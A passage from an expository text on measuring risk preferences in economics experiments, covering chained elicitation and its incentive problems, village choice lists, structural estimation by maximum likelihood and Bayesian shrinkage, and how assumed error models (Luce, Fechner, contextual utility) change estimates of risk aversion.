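Abdellaoui found concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses, as prospect theory predicts. His weighting functions also agreed with earlier estimates that had relied on formulas. A change in probability mattered more when it turned an impossible prize into a possible one, or a likely prize into a certain one, than when it came in the middle of the range. People also gave more weight to a chance of losing than to an equal chance of winning. The agreement supports the formulas, since a badly chosen formula could have created the earlier pattern by itself.

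### Why truthful answers may not pay

A chain is difficult to combine with real payment, because a subject can improve later questions by answering an early one falsely. Suppose the experimenter pays for one randomly chosen question, using a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure. In the first question, the experimenter draws an amount. If it is at least as large as the x₁ the subject stated, she plays the toss for that amount or $4. Otherwise, she plays the toss for $16 or $9.

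Someone with r = 0.5 and no probability weighting should say $25. If she says $26, she loses at most 35 cents of value, and only if the draw falls between the two amounts. But her fallback in the second question becomes a toss for $26 or $9 instead of $25 or $9, which is worth about 40 cents more to her. If she says $49, the fallback toss is worth as much to her as a sure $25, compared with $16 if she had answered truthfully. Later lotteries in the chain also improve. A subject who understands the design therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the experimenter will mistake the exaggeration for a preference.

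The simplest remedy is not to pay subjects for their answers. Wakker and Deneffe's subjects could see their earlier answers on a separate sheet but had nothing to gain by exaggerating them. Many later researchers also used imaginary prizes, partly because utility is nearly linear over the sums a laboratory can afford. Imaginary prizes let them ask about larger sums, but hypothetical answers are least reliable when the stakes are large.

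Alternatively, the experimenter can hide the chain by finding x₁ through a series of simple choices, rather than asking for it directly, and mixing in unrelated questions. Subjects are then unlikely to notice that their answers determine later prizes, but the method works only if they don't. A third option is to fix the question that will count before the session starts, and then use the subject's answers to work out which lottery she would want in it. Her answers then can't improve the prizes on offer, but she has to understand and believe the arrangement.

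### Mistakes that travel down the chain

An honest subject can still make mistakes, and each one affects every later answer. Wakker and Deneffe point out that if the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth answer will be about three times that in the first. They excluded nine of the 54 people in the life-duration experiment for incomplete or inconsistent answers or for being unable to answer, and four more because no number of years was large enough to answer the last question.

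Blavatskyy found that the middle of the utility curve is where the damage is greatest. Researchers usually set the utility of the first prize to 0 and of the last to 1, which leaves no room for error at the ends. If σ² is the variance of the error in one answer, the variance of the inferred utility of prize i is

i × (1 − i/n) × σ² / w(p)²,

which is largest when i is half of n. In a chain of four steps based on a coin toss with a weight of 0.42, the standard error at the middle is about 2.4 times σ. A more likely event would have a larger weight and therefore produce a smaller error.

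A shorter chain reduces the problem. With two trade-off questions and one question about probability, the experimenter can find the probability to which a person gives a decision weight of one half. The certainty equivalent of a lottery with this probability then has a utility halfway between those of its two prizes, and further certainty equivalents can divide each half again. Blavatskyy showed that this procedure has the smallest total error once the sequence of outcomes is long enough, provided that trade-off questions are at least as noisy as the others. If all questions are equally noisy and the decision weight is at most one half, a conservative threshold is 19 outcomes, whereas experiments with ordinary trade-off chains had used at most six.

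Errors can also create a false correlation between utility curvature and probability weighting, which the method is supposed to separate. If a subject overstates an early amount by mistake, her utility will look less concave than it is. In the second stage, she will want a better chance of the top prize before giving up that larger sum, so she will also look more pessimistic. A researcher comparing many subjects may then conclude that those with less concave utility distort probabilities more, even if the two traits are unrelated.

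Certainty equivalents with varying odds avoid the chain, but noise can look like probability weighting there too. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) shows that the average answers of people who obey EUT can look like RDU if their utility curves vary at random from one question to the next. Suppose a person obeys EUT, but her r is equally likely to be −1 or 0.5 each time she values a chance of winning $100. Her certainty equivalents average $16 for a 10% chance, $48 for a 50% chance and $88 for a 90% chance. An experimenter who assumes her utility is stable and linear would conclude that she overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

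Some newer methods focus on the weighting function. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) developed a procedure that finds midpoints on the scale of weights without assuming a formula. It works for both known and unknown probabilities. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* describes another method, in which each question narrows the widest remaining gap between an upper and a lower bound on the function. In an online experiment with a representative sample, this method predicted new choices better than the alternatives.

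### Three lists in Vietnamese villages

Researchers working in villages often need a few questions that people with little schooling can answer for money. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, used three fixed choice lists to avoid chained answers. Unlike chained methods, this approach required them to assume specific formulas, and they used CPT with one parameter each for utility curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion.

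In each list, the subject says at which row she would switch from a safer lottery to a riskier one. The prizes are in thousands of dong.

| List | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First, 14 rows | 30% chance of 40, 70% chance of 10 | 10% chance of a prize rising from 68 to 1,700, 90% chance of 5 |
| Second, 14 rows | 90% chance of 40, 10% chance of 30 | 70% chance of a prize rising from 54 to 130, 30% chance of 5 |
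| Third, 7 rows | Even chance of a gain falling from 25 to 1 or a loss rising from 4 to 8 | Even chance of gaining 30 or of a loss falling from 21 to 11 |

The first two lists together put bounds on curvature and weighting. For weighting, the researchers used Drazen Prelec's formula, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), which has much the same shape as Tversky and Kahneman's. Probabilities are undistorted when α is 1 and become more distorted as α falls. A person who overweights small probabilities switches early in the first list because she is drawn to the 10% chance, and late in the second because she underweights the 70% chance. Higher curvature delays the switch in both lists.

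If someone switches at the seventh row of both lists, these combinations fit her answers:

| α | r that fits the first list | r that fits the second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0.6 |
| 0.8 | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| 0.7 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| 0.6 | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

Each list alone is compatible with every row of the table. Only an α near 0.7 and an r near 0.3 fit both.

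The third list puts bounds on λ, the weight of losses relative to equal gains. In its fourth row, the safer lottery gains 1 or loses 4, and the riskier one gains 30 or loses 16. With linear utility, the riskier lottery is better if 30 − 16λ is greater than 1 − 4λ, which requires λ to be below 2.42. The same calculation for the third row gives 1.71, so someone who switches at the fourth row has a λ between these values. With an r of 0.3, the range is 1.70 to 2.27. The range also depends on treating zero as the reference point, an assumption that also matters when researchers estimate CPT from many choices.

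In villages with higher average incomes, people were less loss averse and more patient. A household's own income was related to its patience but not to its attitude to risk. This is in line with Binswanger's results in India. Richer villages may differ from poorer ones in many other ways, and attitudes can affect income as well as result from it. Tanaka and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of income using differences in rainfall and in the household head's ability to work. This works only if neither affects preferences by another route, which is plausible but hard to check. Their estimates of the risk parameters were similar to those obtained with the same method for Chinese farmers.

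Harrison and Rutström objected that the procedure is recursive and gives no standard errors. It is recursive because it calculates λ as if the r from the first two lists were known exactly. Those lists also make no allowance for mistakes. If the person in the example had switched two rows later in the first list, perhaps through inattention, her estimates would have been an r of about 0.4 and an α of about 0.8. The bounds on λ reflect only the gaps between rows, so they would be just as narrow if she had answered carelessly. A regression across many villagers can still show how precisely the researchers have estimated an average relationship. But estimating r and α for one villager uses both of that villager's switches, which leaves no other answer for checking how reliable the estimates are.

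## Estimating a structural model from repeated lottery pairs

In the random lottery pairs design, a subject makes dozens of choices, each between two lotteries, and the experimenter looks for the parameter values that make her full set of answers most probable. Because there are many more questions than parameters, the experimenter can estimate the size of her mistakes as well as her preferences, which was not possible with the three lists used in the Vietnamese villages.

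### A hundred questions, answered twice

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Hey and Orme's *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994). They gave 80 subjects the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. Every prize was £0, £10, £20 or £30, so the pairs differed only in which of these amounts each lottery could pay and how likely each amount was. One randomly drawn pair determined what each subject earned.

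With only four prizes, the same few utilities matter in every question while the odds change. This lets the experimenter separate utility from probability weighting. Under expected utility theory (EUT), halving the chances of winning in both lotteries should not change which one a person prefers. Probability weighting allows the preference to change, as with the earlier subject who took a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4 but preferred a 40% chance of $4 to a 50% chance of $3.

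Asking subjects the same question more than once lets researchers detect noise without assuming any theory of choice. A subject who answers differently the second time has made a mistake, changed her mind or never had a firm preference. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people repeat their earlier choice between lotteries about 75–85% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a person with an 11% error rate would repeat her choice 80% of the time. Errors are probably more common when the two lotteries are almost equally good, and the statistical model has to allow for that.

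### From a trial value of r to a probability

The calculation starts with a guess. The experimenter picks a trial value of r and computes the expected utility (EU) of both lotteries in a pair. She then divides the difference by a noise parameter, μ, and converts the result into a probability of choice:

P(risky) = Φ((EU of risky − EU of safe) / μ).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument increases. It equals 0.5 when the two lotteries are equally good, 0.84 when the risky one is better by μ, and 0.16 when it is worse by μ. Someone with a small μ almost always chooses the lottery she values more, while someone with a very large μ chooses almost at random. Economists call this the Fechner form of error. The main alternative, the Luce form, uses the ratio of the two utilities instead of their difference.

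Row 6 of Holt and Laury's list offers a 60% chance of the higher prize, which is $2.00 in the safe lottery and $3.85 in the risky one. The lower prizes are $1.60 and $0.10. With μ = 0.2, two trial values of r give:

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, safe | 2.186 | 2.709 |
| Expected utility, risky | 2.316 | 2.608 |
| Difference | 0.130 | −0.101 |
| Difference divided by 0.2 | 0.65 | −0.51 |
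| Probability of choosing risky | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Probability of choosing safe | 0.26 | 0.69 |

A subject with r = 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely to choose the safe lottery as one with r = 0.3. A safe choice is therefore evidence for the higher value, but it doesn't rule out the lower one. It would if the experimenter used bounds on r instead.

### Finding the maximum

The probability of a whole set of answers, for given values of r and μ, is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. This product is the likelihood. With a hundred answers it becomes extremely small, so researchers add up the logarithms instead:

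ln L(r, μ) = Σ ln P(the option the subject chose).

The same values of r and μ maximise both the likelihood and the log-likelihood. A computer tries one pair of values after another, moving in whichever direction raises the log-likelihood, until no further change increases it. The final values are the maximum likelihood estimates.

The subject from Holt and Laury's list whose answers no single r could explain chose the safe option in the first four rows, the risky one in row 5, the safe one in row 6 and the risky one from row 7 on. The table shows the probability of her answers at five values of r, with μ still at 0.2.

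| r | Risky in row 5 | Safe in row 6 | Other eight answers | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.78 | −5.68 |
| 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.94 | −3.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.98 | −3.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.94 | −3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.83 | −4.34 |

A low r explains row 5 and a high r explains row 6, so the log-likelihood peaks in between, at an r of about 0.29. The standard error depends on how quickly the log-likelihood falls on either side of that peak. The faster it falls, the worse nearby values of r fit and the smaller the standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.13.

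But the experimenter doesn't know that μ is 0.2. When she estimates it along with r, the estimates become about 0.28 for r and 0.39 for μ. The higher μ means the subject's choices look noisier, so each answer carries less information about r, and the standard error of r rises to about 0.22. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.15 to 0.7, which includes both mild risk loving and considerable risk aversion. A hundred equally informative answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

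A consistent subject's parameters are harder to estimate. If she switches once, between rows 5 and 6, then any r between 0.15 and 0.41 makes her ten answers almost certain as long as μ is close to zero. The log-likelihood therefore has no single highest point, and the estimation routine keeps lowering μ without converging on an r. Lottery pairs closer in value to her would solve this, but an experimenter doesn't know in advance which pairs those are and so has to ask about many.

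### One r for everybody, or no formula at all

When each person gives few answers, researchers often pool the data and estimate one r for the whole group. Harrison and Rutström did this in their 2008 review, using choices between lottery pairs of this kind. With Fechner errors, they estimated r at about 0.61. Someone with that r would value the coin toss for $36 or $4 at about $15.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral Econometrics for Psychologists*, estimated a lower r from a version of Hey and Orme's experiment that they ran in Florida. Their 158 students each made 60 choices over prizes of up to about $15, and were paid for three of them. In the simplest model, r was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27, which puts the same coin toss at about $18. The estimate may be lower partly because this model had no separate noise parameter. The exponent in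 the utility formula therefore set both the curvature and the size of the differences in utility relative to the noise, which determines how reliably people choose the better lottery.

Pooled standard errors must also account for which person made each choice. The students in Andersen and colleagues' study made more than 9,000 choices, but sixty choices by one student provide much less information about students in general than one choice by each of sixty students. Researchers therefore cluster the standard errors by person, which allows each person's choices to be correlated.

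Hey and Orme used the same four prizes throughout their questions, so the experimenter can treat the utility of each prize as a separate unknown instead of using the utility formula. Only the relative sizes of utilities matter, so she can set u(£0) at 0 and u(£30) at 1, and estimate u(£10), u(£20) and μ. (Fixing μ at 1 and estimating u(£30) is equivalent.) She calculates the likelihood as before, with the candidate utilities in place of a trial r.

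The free estimates then provide a check on the formula. With r = 0.61, u(£10) should be 0.65 and u(£20) should be 0.85. If the estimates were 0.65 and 0.75 instead, the first would imply an r of about 0.61 and the second an r of about 0.29. Reporting a single r would average over this difference and give the utility curve the wrong shape. The disadvantage of the free estimates is that they describe only four points, so they cannot predict how the person would value a lottery with a prize of £15 unless the researcher decides how to join the points.

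Chen and Liu propose a compromise for larger sets of prizes. They don't assume a formula for the utility curve, but they require it to rise, to flatten as prizes grow and not to be too steep anywhere. These restrictions keep a few mistaken answers from producing an absurd curve. However, a curve that has to flatten can't describe a risk lover, so experimenters can't use the method to test whether someone is risk loving. Their numerical tests used a simulated decision maker, not human subjects.

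### Expected utility theory and its rivals

Hey and Orme mainly wanted to find out whether the generalisations of EUT that theorists had developed in the 1980s described people better than EUT did. They estimated EUT and several rivals, including rank-dependent utility (RDU), separately for each subject.

A theory with an extra parameter nearly always fits somewhat better, even if the parameter only helps it fit mistakes. Suppose a subject's answers have a log-likelihood of −50.0 under EUT and −48.5 under RDU, which adds a weighting parameter. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain, or 3.0. This is below 3.84, the value it would exceed 5% of the time if the extra parameter were unnecessary, so the subject's answers are not significant evidence against EUT. Hey and Orme used the Akaike information criterion to rank theories that are not special cases of one another. It in effect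 subtracts one point of log-likelihood for every parameter. In this example RDU ranks higher by half a point, so the two methods can favor different theories for the same subject.

For many subjects, Hey and Orme could not establish that rival theories were better than expected utility theory (EUT). A rival theory fit some subjects' choices significantly better, but EUT plus noise seemed a reasonable approximation to much of the observed behavior. They suggested that economists should think harder about the noise.

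That conclusion is weaker than a finding that most people obey EUT. A test on one person's answers will often miss moderate probability weighting if those answers are noisy. Conversely, if all 80 subjects obeyed EUT, a test at the 5% level would still favour any given rival for about four of them, and a researcher who tried several rivals would find more.

Newer work by Quah and co-authors (2025) also supports their emphasis on noise. It tested all the axioms of EUT together, for each subject separately, without assuming a formula for utility. RDU and similar theories drop the independence axiom but still require people to rank options consistently and prefer better chances of larger prizes. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from these more basic requirements. If so, replacing EUT with RDU addresses only the smaller departures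 for most people. The larger ones may not be ordinary mistakes, because a person can also violate the basic requirements systematically.

### Effects on preferences and effects on mistakes

In a structural model, a researcher can let a parameter depend on who the subject is or what she has been shown. Andersen and colleagues replaced the single parameter with a constant plus an effect for women, and estimated both at once. The estimated coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, was 0.17 for men and 0.28 for women, and the standard error of the difference was about 0.03. At these estimates, the average man would value the coin toss for $36 or $4 at about $18.70 and the average woman at about $17.80. The researchers did not control for other possible differences between the men and women in their sample.

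A treatment enters in the same way. Suppose an experimenter prints the expected value of each lottery on the screen for half the subjects. She can write

r = r₀ + r₁ × Shown, and μ = μ₀ + μ₁ × Shown,

where Shown is 1 for people who see the expected values and 0 for everyone else. A negative r₁ would mean that people choose as if they were less risk averse once they see the averages. A negative μ₁ would mean that they make fewer mistakes. A simple count of safe choices could move for either reason.

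The distinction between preferences and mistakes matters most in samples of the general population. In *Structural Models in Behavioral Economics and Experimental Economics*, Wengström describes an online experiment that he published with von Gaudecker and van Soest in 2011. Their 1,422 participants belonged to the CentERpanel, a Dutch household panel, and each made 28 to 56 choices between lotteries, arranged in short choice lists. The researchers estimated how the parameters were distributed across people rather than estimating each person's parameters separately. They assumed a joint normal distribution, after a transformation that kept each parameter within its permitted range, and estimated its averages, its spread and its relation to personal characteristics.

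The model used a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion for positive prizes. The median participant's estimate implies that a coin toss for €36 or €4 is worth about €16 to her. Losses counted 2.4 times as much as gains. The model included two kinds of error. The median participant answered at random about 8% of the time, and in her other choices she could misjudge which lottery was worth more. With both kinds of error, she would choose the better lottery 88% of the time if it was worth €10 more to her, but only 55% of the time if it was worth €1 more.

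More educated people were less risk averse and made substantially fewer errors. Older people were more risk averse and made more errors, and women were more risk averse, more loss averse and more inconsistent than men. Wealth had little effect on risk attitudes, as in Binswanger's villages, but wealthier people made fewer errors. On an ordinary choice list, a group that made more errors would look different even if its preferences were the same, because careless answers pull the number of safe choices towards the middle. The structural estimates separate preferences from errors, provided the model describes the errors correctly.

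### Choices that the experiment never offered

Most of these advantages depend on formulas, and a formula can fit every choice in an experiment and still fail outside it. Holt and Laury, for example, estimated a utility function in which relative risk aversion rises with the prize. A person with that function and a person with constant relative risk aversion of 0.3 would both value a coin toss that pays $3.60 or $0.40 at $1.77. No experiment with prizes of a few dollars could realistically distinguish them. If the prizes were a hundred times as large, the person with constant relative risk aversion would value the toss at $177 and the other would value it at $120.

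The standard error can be small despite such a gap, because it measures the uncertainty about r assuming the formula is right. An economist who takes an r from lotteries over £30 and applies it to a pension or a house is relying almost entirely on the formula.

The other drawback is the number of questions. A hundred choices take time and concentration, and when only one of them counts for payment, subjects have little to lose from a careless answer. Tired or bored subjects make more mistakes, so the experimenter needs more choices.

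Even a long questionnaire doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate for each person. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) estimates risk attitudes separately for 253 individuals. Three of them always chose the less risky lottery and, when both options were sure sums, the smaller sum. The parameters that best fit these answers describe people who are extremely risk loving and always choose the opposite of what they want. Another three said they were indifferent between the lotteries in every pair, and for them any value of r fits equally well if the noise is large enough.

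### Borrowing information from other people

One remedy is to use the other subjects' answers to estimate which attitudes are plausible. In a hierarchical model, each person has her own parameters, but the researcher assumes that these come from a common distribution and estimates the distribution and the individual parameters together. The distribution serves as a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before the researcher looks at a particular person's answers. Bayesian estimation combines this prior with the likelihood of her answers to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is after taking her answers into account.

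The effect is easiest to see for a single parameter. If both the prior and the person's own estimate are roughly normal, then her new estimate is

k × (her own estimate) + (1 − k) × (the group average), with k = σ² / (σ² + s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of r across people and s is the standard error of her own estimate. Suppose the group has an average r of 0.4 and a σ of 0.35, and two people each have an estimate of 1.5 from their own answers. One answered so consistently that her s is 0.1. Her new estimate is 1.42. The other has an s of 0.7, and his falls to 0.62, because such an extreme value is more likely to come from noisy answers than from a very unusual attitude. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

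*Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences* (Gao, Harrison and Tchernis, 2021) applied the method to 111 people who each made 80 choices between lotteries. It used RDU with one parameter for utility, two for probability weighting and one for noise. It jointly estimated 452 parameters, with four for each person and eight for the averages and variances of the common distributions.

Maximum likelihood had failed for 31 of these 111 people. For nine, it gave no estimates under any model that earlier researchers had tried, and for another 22 it failed with this version of RDU. Part of the reason is that a computer can fail to find the maximum where the likelihood is nearly flat. Bayesian estimation averages over all the values in proportion to their plausibility, so it doesn't need to find the maximum, and it produced estimates for everyone. If someone's answers contained no information,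 her estimate would reproduce the prior. For most of those first nine people, the estimates were not close to the group average, so their answers contained usable information.

Where maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation both worked, they usually gave similar results. The large disagreements came from people whose maximum likelihood estimates were extreme. One person's estimates combined sharply convex utility, which makes someone seek risk, with severe pessimism about the odds. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a modest risk premium. The Bayesian estimates gave the same premium with slightly concave utility and mild pessimism. Her choices alone could barely distinguish the two descriptions, and the prior favoured the less extreme one.

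The choice of estimation method affects how an economist would judge people's other decisions. The same 111 people had also decided 24 times whether to buy insurance against a known chance of losing money. Gao and colleagues used each person's estimated preferences to work out whether each decision had made her better or worse off. For example, if she values facing the risk as much as a sure $16, and the policy would leave her with $17, she gains $1 by buying it and loses $1 by declining. With the Bayesian estimates, losses of more than $5 almost disappeared, small losses became more common, and people seemed to have chosen better overall. For three people, the estimated r fell from between 3 and 4.5 to between 0.1 and 0.4, which changed whether most of their insurance decisions counted as gains or losses.

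Insurance choices look better under the Bayesian estimates, but that alone is not evidence for the estimates, because a choice that looks poor may really be poor. A stronger argument is that an r of 4 estimated from noisy answers is implausible when almost everyone else is far below it. That argument relies on the assumed distribution of r. If the population had two distinct groups, one nearly risk neutral and one very cautious, a prior with a single peak would pull the estimates for both groups towards a middle value that fits hardly anyone. Gao and colleagues warn about this case, and about samples so small or noisy that the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

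The method also allows shorter experiments. Gao and colleagues report that they could judge the insurance decisions reliably with far fewer lottery choices from each person, which matters most in field studies, where participants won't answer 80 questions. Fewer choices are enough because the method also draws on the other participants' choices, so the reduction is largest when those participants resemble the person in question. If someone's risk attitude is unusual, a short questionnaire will make her look more typical than she is.

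## How the assumed form of error changes the result

Holt and Laury found that their subjects made more safe choices as the prizes grew. Based on their structural estimates, they attributed this to relative risk aversion that rises with the stakes. In their 2008 review, Harrison and Rutström estimated the same utility function from the same choices, changing only the error specification, and the rise in relative risk aversion was no longer statistically significant.

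### Ratios and differences of utility

Holt and Laury had used Luce errors, under which the probability of a choice depends on the ratio of the two expected utilities (EU):

P(risky) = EU_risky^(1/μ) / (EU_risky^(1/μ) + EU_safe^(1/μ)).

Under Fechner errors, it depends on the difference between the two instead. In both forms, a larger μ makes choices more random.

The utility function was Holt and Laury's two-parameter form, which economists call expo-power. As a approaches zero, it becomes the usual formula with constant relative risk aversion r. When r is zero, absolute risk aversion is constant instead. In between, relative risk aversion rises with the prize only if a is positive. The estimates imply these values:

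| Errors | r | a | Relative risk aversion at $2 | At $40 | At $180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 0.27 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| Fechner | 0.68 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With Fechner errors, the standard error of a is 0.059, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.16. This interval includes both zero and values at which risk aversion would rise noticeably, so the Fechner estimates don't settle whether it rises.

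Suppose that a is zero and every prize becomes 20 times as large. Both expected utilities grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Luce choice probabilities depend only on that ratio, so a model with Luce errors can explain extra safe choices only if a is positive. With Fechner errors, choices become less random because they depend on the difference between the expected utilities, which grows with the prizes. In row 6 of Holt and Laury's list, someone with r = 0.3 and μ = 0.2 would then take the risky lottery 74% of the time at the original prizes and practically always at 20 times those prizes.

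Subjects can seem more risk averse at higher prizes just because they choose less randomly. A subject with a constant r of 0.68 is almost indifferent in row 7, so she would make six or seven safe choices without errors, and an average of five if she were purely guessing. If her μ is 3, she will average 5.6 safe choices at the original prizes, 6.2 at 20 times and 6.4 at 90 times. Holt and Laury's subjects averaged 5.2, 6.0 and 7.2. Less random choice could produce much of the first increase, but not the average at 90 times, which came from only 18 people. This explanation also requires subjects to be very careless. With μ = 3, the subject would 38% of the time choose a sure $2.00 over a sure $3.85.

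Harrison and Rutström found that the Luce form fits these data better, which favours Holt and Laury's conclusion. But both models use the same r and a for everyone, so the comparison only shows which of two simplified descriptions is closer to the data.

### When greater risk aversion predicts riskier choices

Fechner errors cause another difficulty when researchers compare people. Suppose a subject chooses between a sure $20 and a coin toss that pays $45 or $10. The table shows what the toss is worth to the subject at different values of r, and how often the subject should choose it if μ is 0.01. The last column uses contextual utility, a different error specification that the next part of this section explains.

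| r | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Chance of choosing it, Fechner | Chance of choosing it, contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.21 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | $18.48 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 2 | $16.36 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 3 | $13.81 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 5 | $11.88 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A subject with r = 5 loses more than $8 of value by taking the toss instead of the sure $20, yet the Fechner model predicts that she will take it half the time. This happens because the utility formula gives very small numbers at r = 5. The sure $20 has a utility of −0.0000016 and the toss has one of −0.0000125, so the difference between them is negligible next to noise of 0.01.

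Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, traces the problem to a gap in the theory. Under standard results, if one person is indifferent between a safe and a risky lottery, a more risk-averse person will prefer the safe one. This doesn't imply that the difference in utility between the two lotteries keeps growing as risk aversion rises, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester (2018) showed that, with the usual formulas for constant relative or absolute risk aversion, the difference eventually shrinks for every pair in which greater risk aversion can only shift preference towards the safer lottery.

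This makes r harder to estimate. If a subject takes the toss 13% of the time and μ is 0.01, her r could be either 1.31 or 2. The problem is worst when researchers let r differ between people but give everyone the same μ. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* uses one set of experimental data to compare this approach with giving each person a separate μ. The estimates of r were squashed into a narrow range when μ was common, but mostly agreed with those from models that avoid the problem when each person had a separate μ.

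### Contextual utility and random parameters

Wilcox's remedy is to measure the difference in utility against the range of utilities in the choice at hand:

P(risky) = Φ((EU_risky − EU_safe) / (μ × [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)])).

The best and worst prizes are those in the pair of lotteries, so here the range is u($45) − u($10). As r increases, this range shrinks along with the difference in expected utility, so the shrinkage alone does not push their ratio toward zero. The last column of the table uses this formula with μ = 0.13. Wilcox borrowed the idea from experiments on perception, in which people confuse two tones more often when the tones they hear cover a wider range. In Hey and Orme's data, contextual utility explained choices as well as or better than the alternatives and was especially good at predicting new ones.

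Letting each person have her own μ is a less complete remedy. Wilcox estimated r and μ separately for 53 people who had each made 500 choices in an experiment by John Hey. More risk-averse people had a smaller μ, and the difference was just about large enough for greater risk aversion to mean safer choices among that experiment's prizes of £0 to £150. But if the same relationship held for prizes of £100, £150 and £200, the problem would return.

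Contextual utility guarantees the right ordering for lotteries over the same three prizes, but Apesteguia and Ballester showed that it can fail when there are more. They proposed a random parameter model instead, in which the only noise is in r. For each choice, the subject acts on a new value of r drawn from her own distribution. She takes the toss over the sure $20 whenever that value is below about 1.21. With a standard deviation of 0.7, this happens 13% of the time if her r averages 2 and almost never if it averages 5.

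The model assigns zero probability to some mistakes that subjects make. For example, no value of r makes a sure $2.00 better than a sure $3.85, yet some subjects choose the $2.00. Researchers therefore usually add a "tremble", a small probability that the subject answers at random.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, argue that the utility formulas are at fault as well as the errors. In their example, Anne is more risk averse (r = 0.8) than Bob (r = 0.3), whose choices are noisier. Between a sure $14 and an even chance of $6 or $22, Anne takes the safe option 64% of the time and Bob 63%. When all the prizes triple, Anne takes it 68% of the time and Bob 77%. An economist who saw only the larger prizes could conclude that Bob was more risk averse.

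They prove that such reversals must occur for some lotteries even if noise differs between people and varies smoothly from one pair of lotteries to another. With constant relative risk aversion, the curvature of Bob's utility function relative to Anne's grows without limit as the prizes increase, so his preference for safety eventually produces the larger difference in utility. Sung and Wincelberg recommend functions for which this ratio has a limit, such as a weighted sum of two fixed power functions whose weights alone differ between people. A given experiment need not contain a reversal, but tripling the prizes is a modest change for anyone who wants to predict choices outside the laboratory.

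*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* argues that theorists sometimes demand too much of a model. For example, a coin toss for $30 or $10 becomes riskier if an even chance of $40 or $20 replaces the $30. Someone with r = 1 values the original toss at 50 cents more than the riskier version. Someone with r = 5 cares so much about the $10 outcome that the difference is only 6 cents, so it is reasonable for a model to predict that she will choose more randomly. The paper therefore requires safer choices from people with higher r only where the money value of the preference for safety also increases with r, as it does in Holt and Laury's pairs and in the choice between $20 and the toss. It proposes adding the noise to that money value instead of to utility, which solves the problem in the table without ruling out every model in which the strength of a preference affects the error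 rate.

The choice of error model sometimes matters little and sometimes changes the whole description of the subjects. In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) gave Greek students Holt and Laury's list with the original prizes and with prizes five times as large. They estimated r between 0.64 and 0.68 with both Luce and Fechner errors, whether they assumed expected utility theory (EUT) or rank-dependent utility (RDU). Adding contextual utility to the model with Fechner errors lowered the EUT estimate to about 0.58. Under RDU, it moved r close to zero and raised the weighting parameter γ to about 3, which gives a 50% chance a decision weight of only 0.2.

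Someone with r = 0.58 and someone with linear utility and γ = 3 both make six safe choices on Holt and Laury's list, even though the two descriptions sound very different. The lists could barely separate these explanations, so the assumed form of error determined which one the estimates favored. Across all the models that Drichoutis and Lusk tried, including some that combined the two theories, r ranged from −0.63 to 0.69. Contextual utility improved the fit in every case, but it couldn't make up for how little information the choices contained.

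### Inattention that looks like a risk attitude

All these models assume that errors come from comparing two lotteries imprecisely. A subject who isn't paying attention may not compare them at all, and her apparent risk attitude then depends on the task. Random answers average five safe choices on Holt and Laury's list, which looks like mild risk aversion, and 50 boxes in the bomb task, which looks like risk neutrality.

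Someone who answers a ten-row choice list at random makes five safe choices on average, so partial inattention moves a subject's expected number of safe choices towards five. Suppose a subject would make six safe choices if she were careful, but answers 30% of the rows at random. She will average 5.7 and look less risk averse than she is. Someone equally inattentive who would make three if she were careful will average 3.6 and look more risk averse than she is.

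Decision errors could explain why some studies find that people with higher cognitive ability are less risk averse and others find the opposite. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 estimates from 30 studies and found no credible relationship overall. They could account for the apparent correlations by whether errors in each task would look like risk aversion or risk seeking. If people with lower ability make more errors, they can appear more risk averse than others in one task and more risk seeking in another, even when everyone has the same preferences.

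A real relationship can exist in some groups even when the average is near zero. In the Dutch household panel, more educated people were less risk averse even in a model that allowed them to make fewer errors. But education isn't the same as cognitive ability, and the estimate depends on the model describing the errors correctly.

In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) estimated how much inattention matters, using the answers of 1,224 Canadian high school seniors to 55 paid choices between lotteries. Some of the choices followed Holt and Laury's design. The others, based on Eckel and Grossman's gambles, were harder because they had no easy first and last rows and no clear pattern from row to row.

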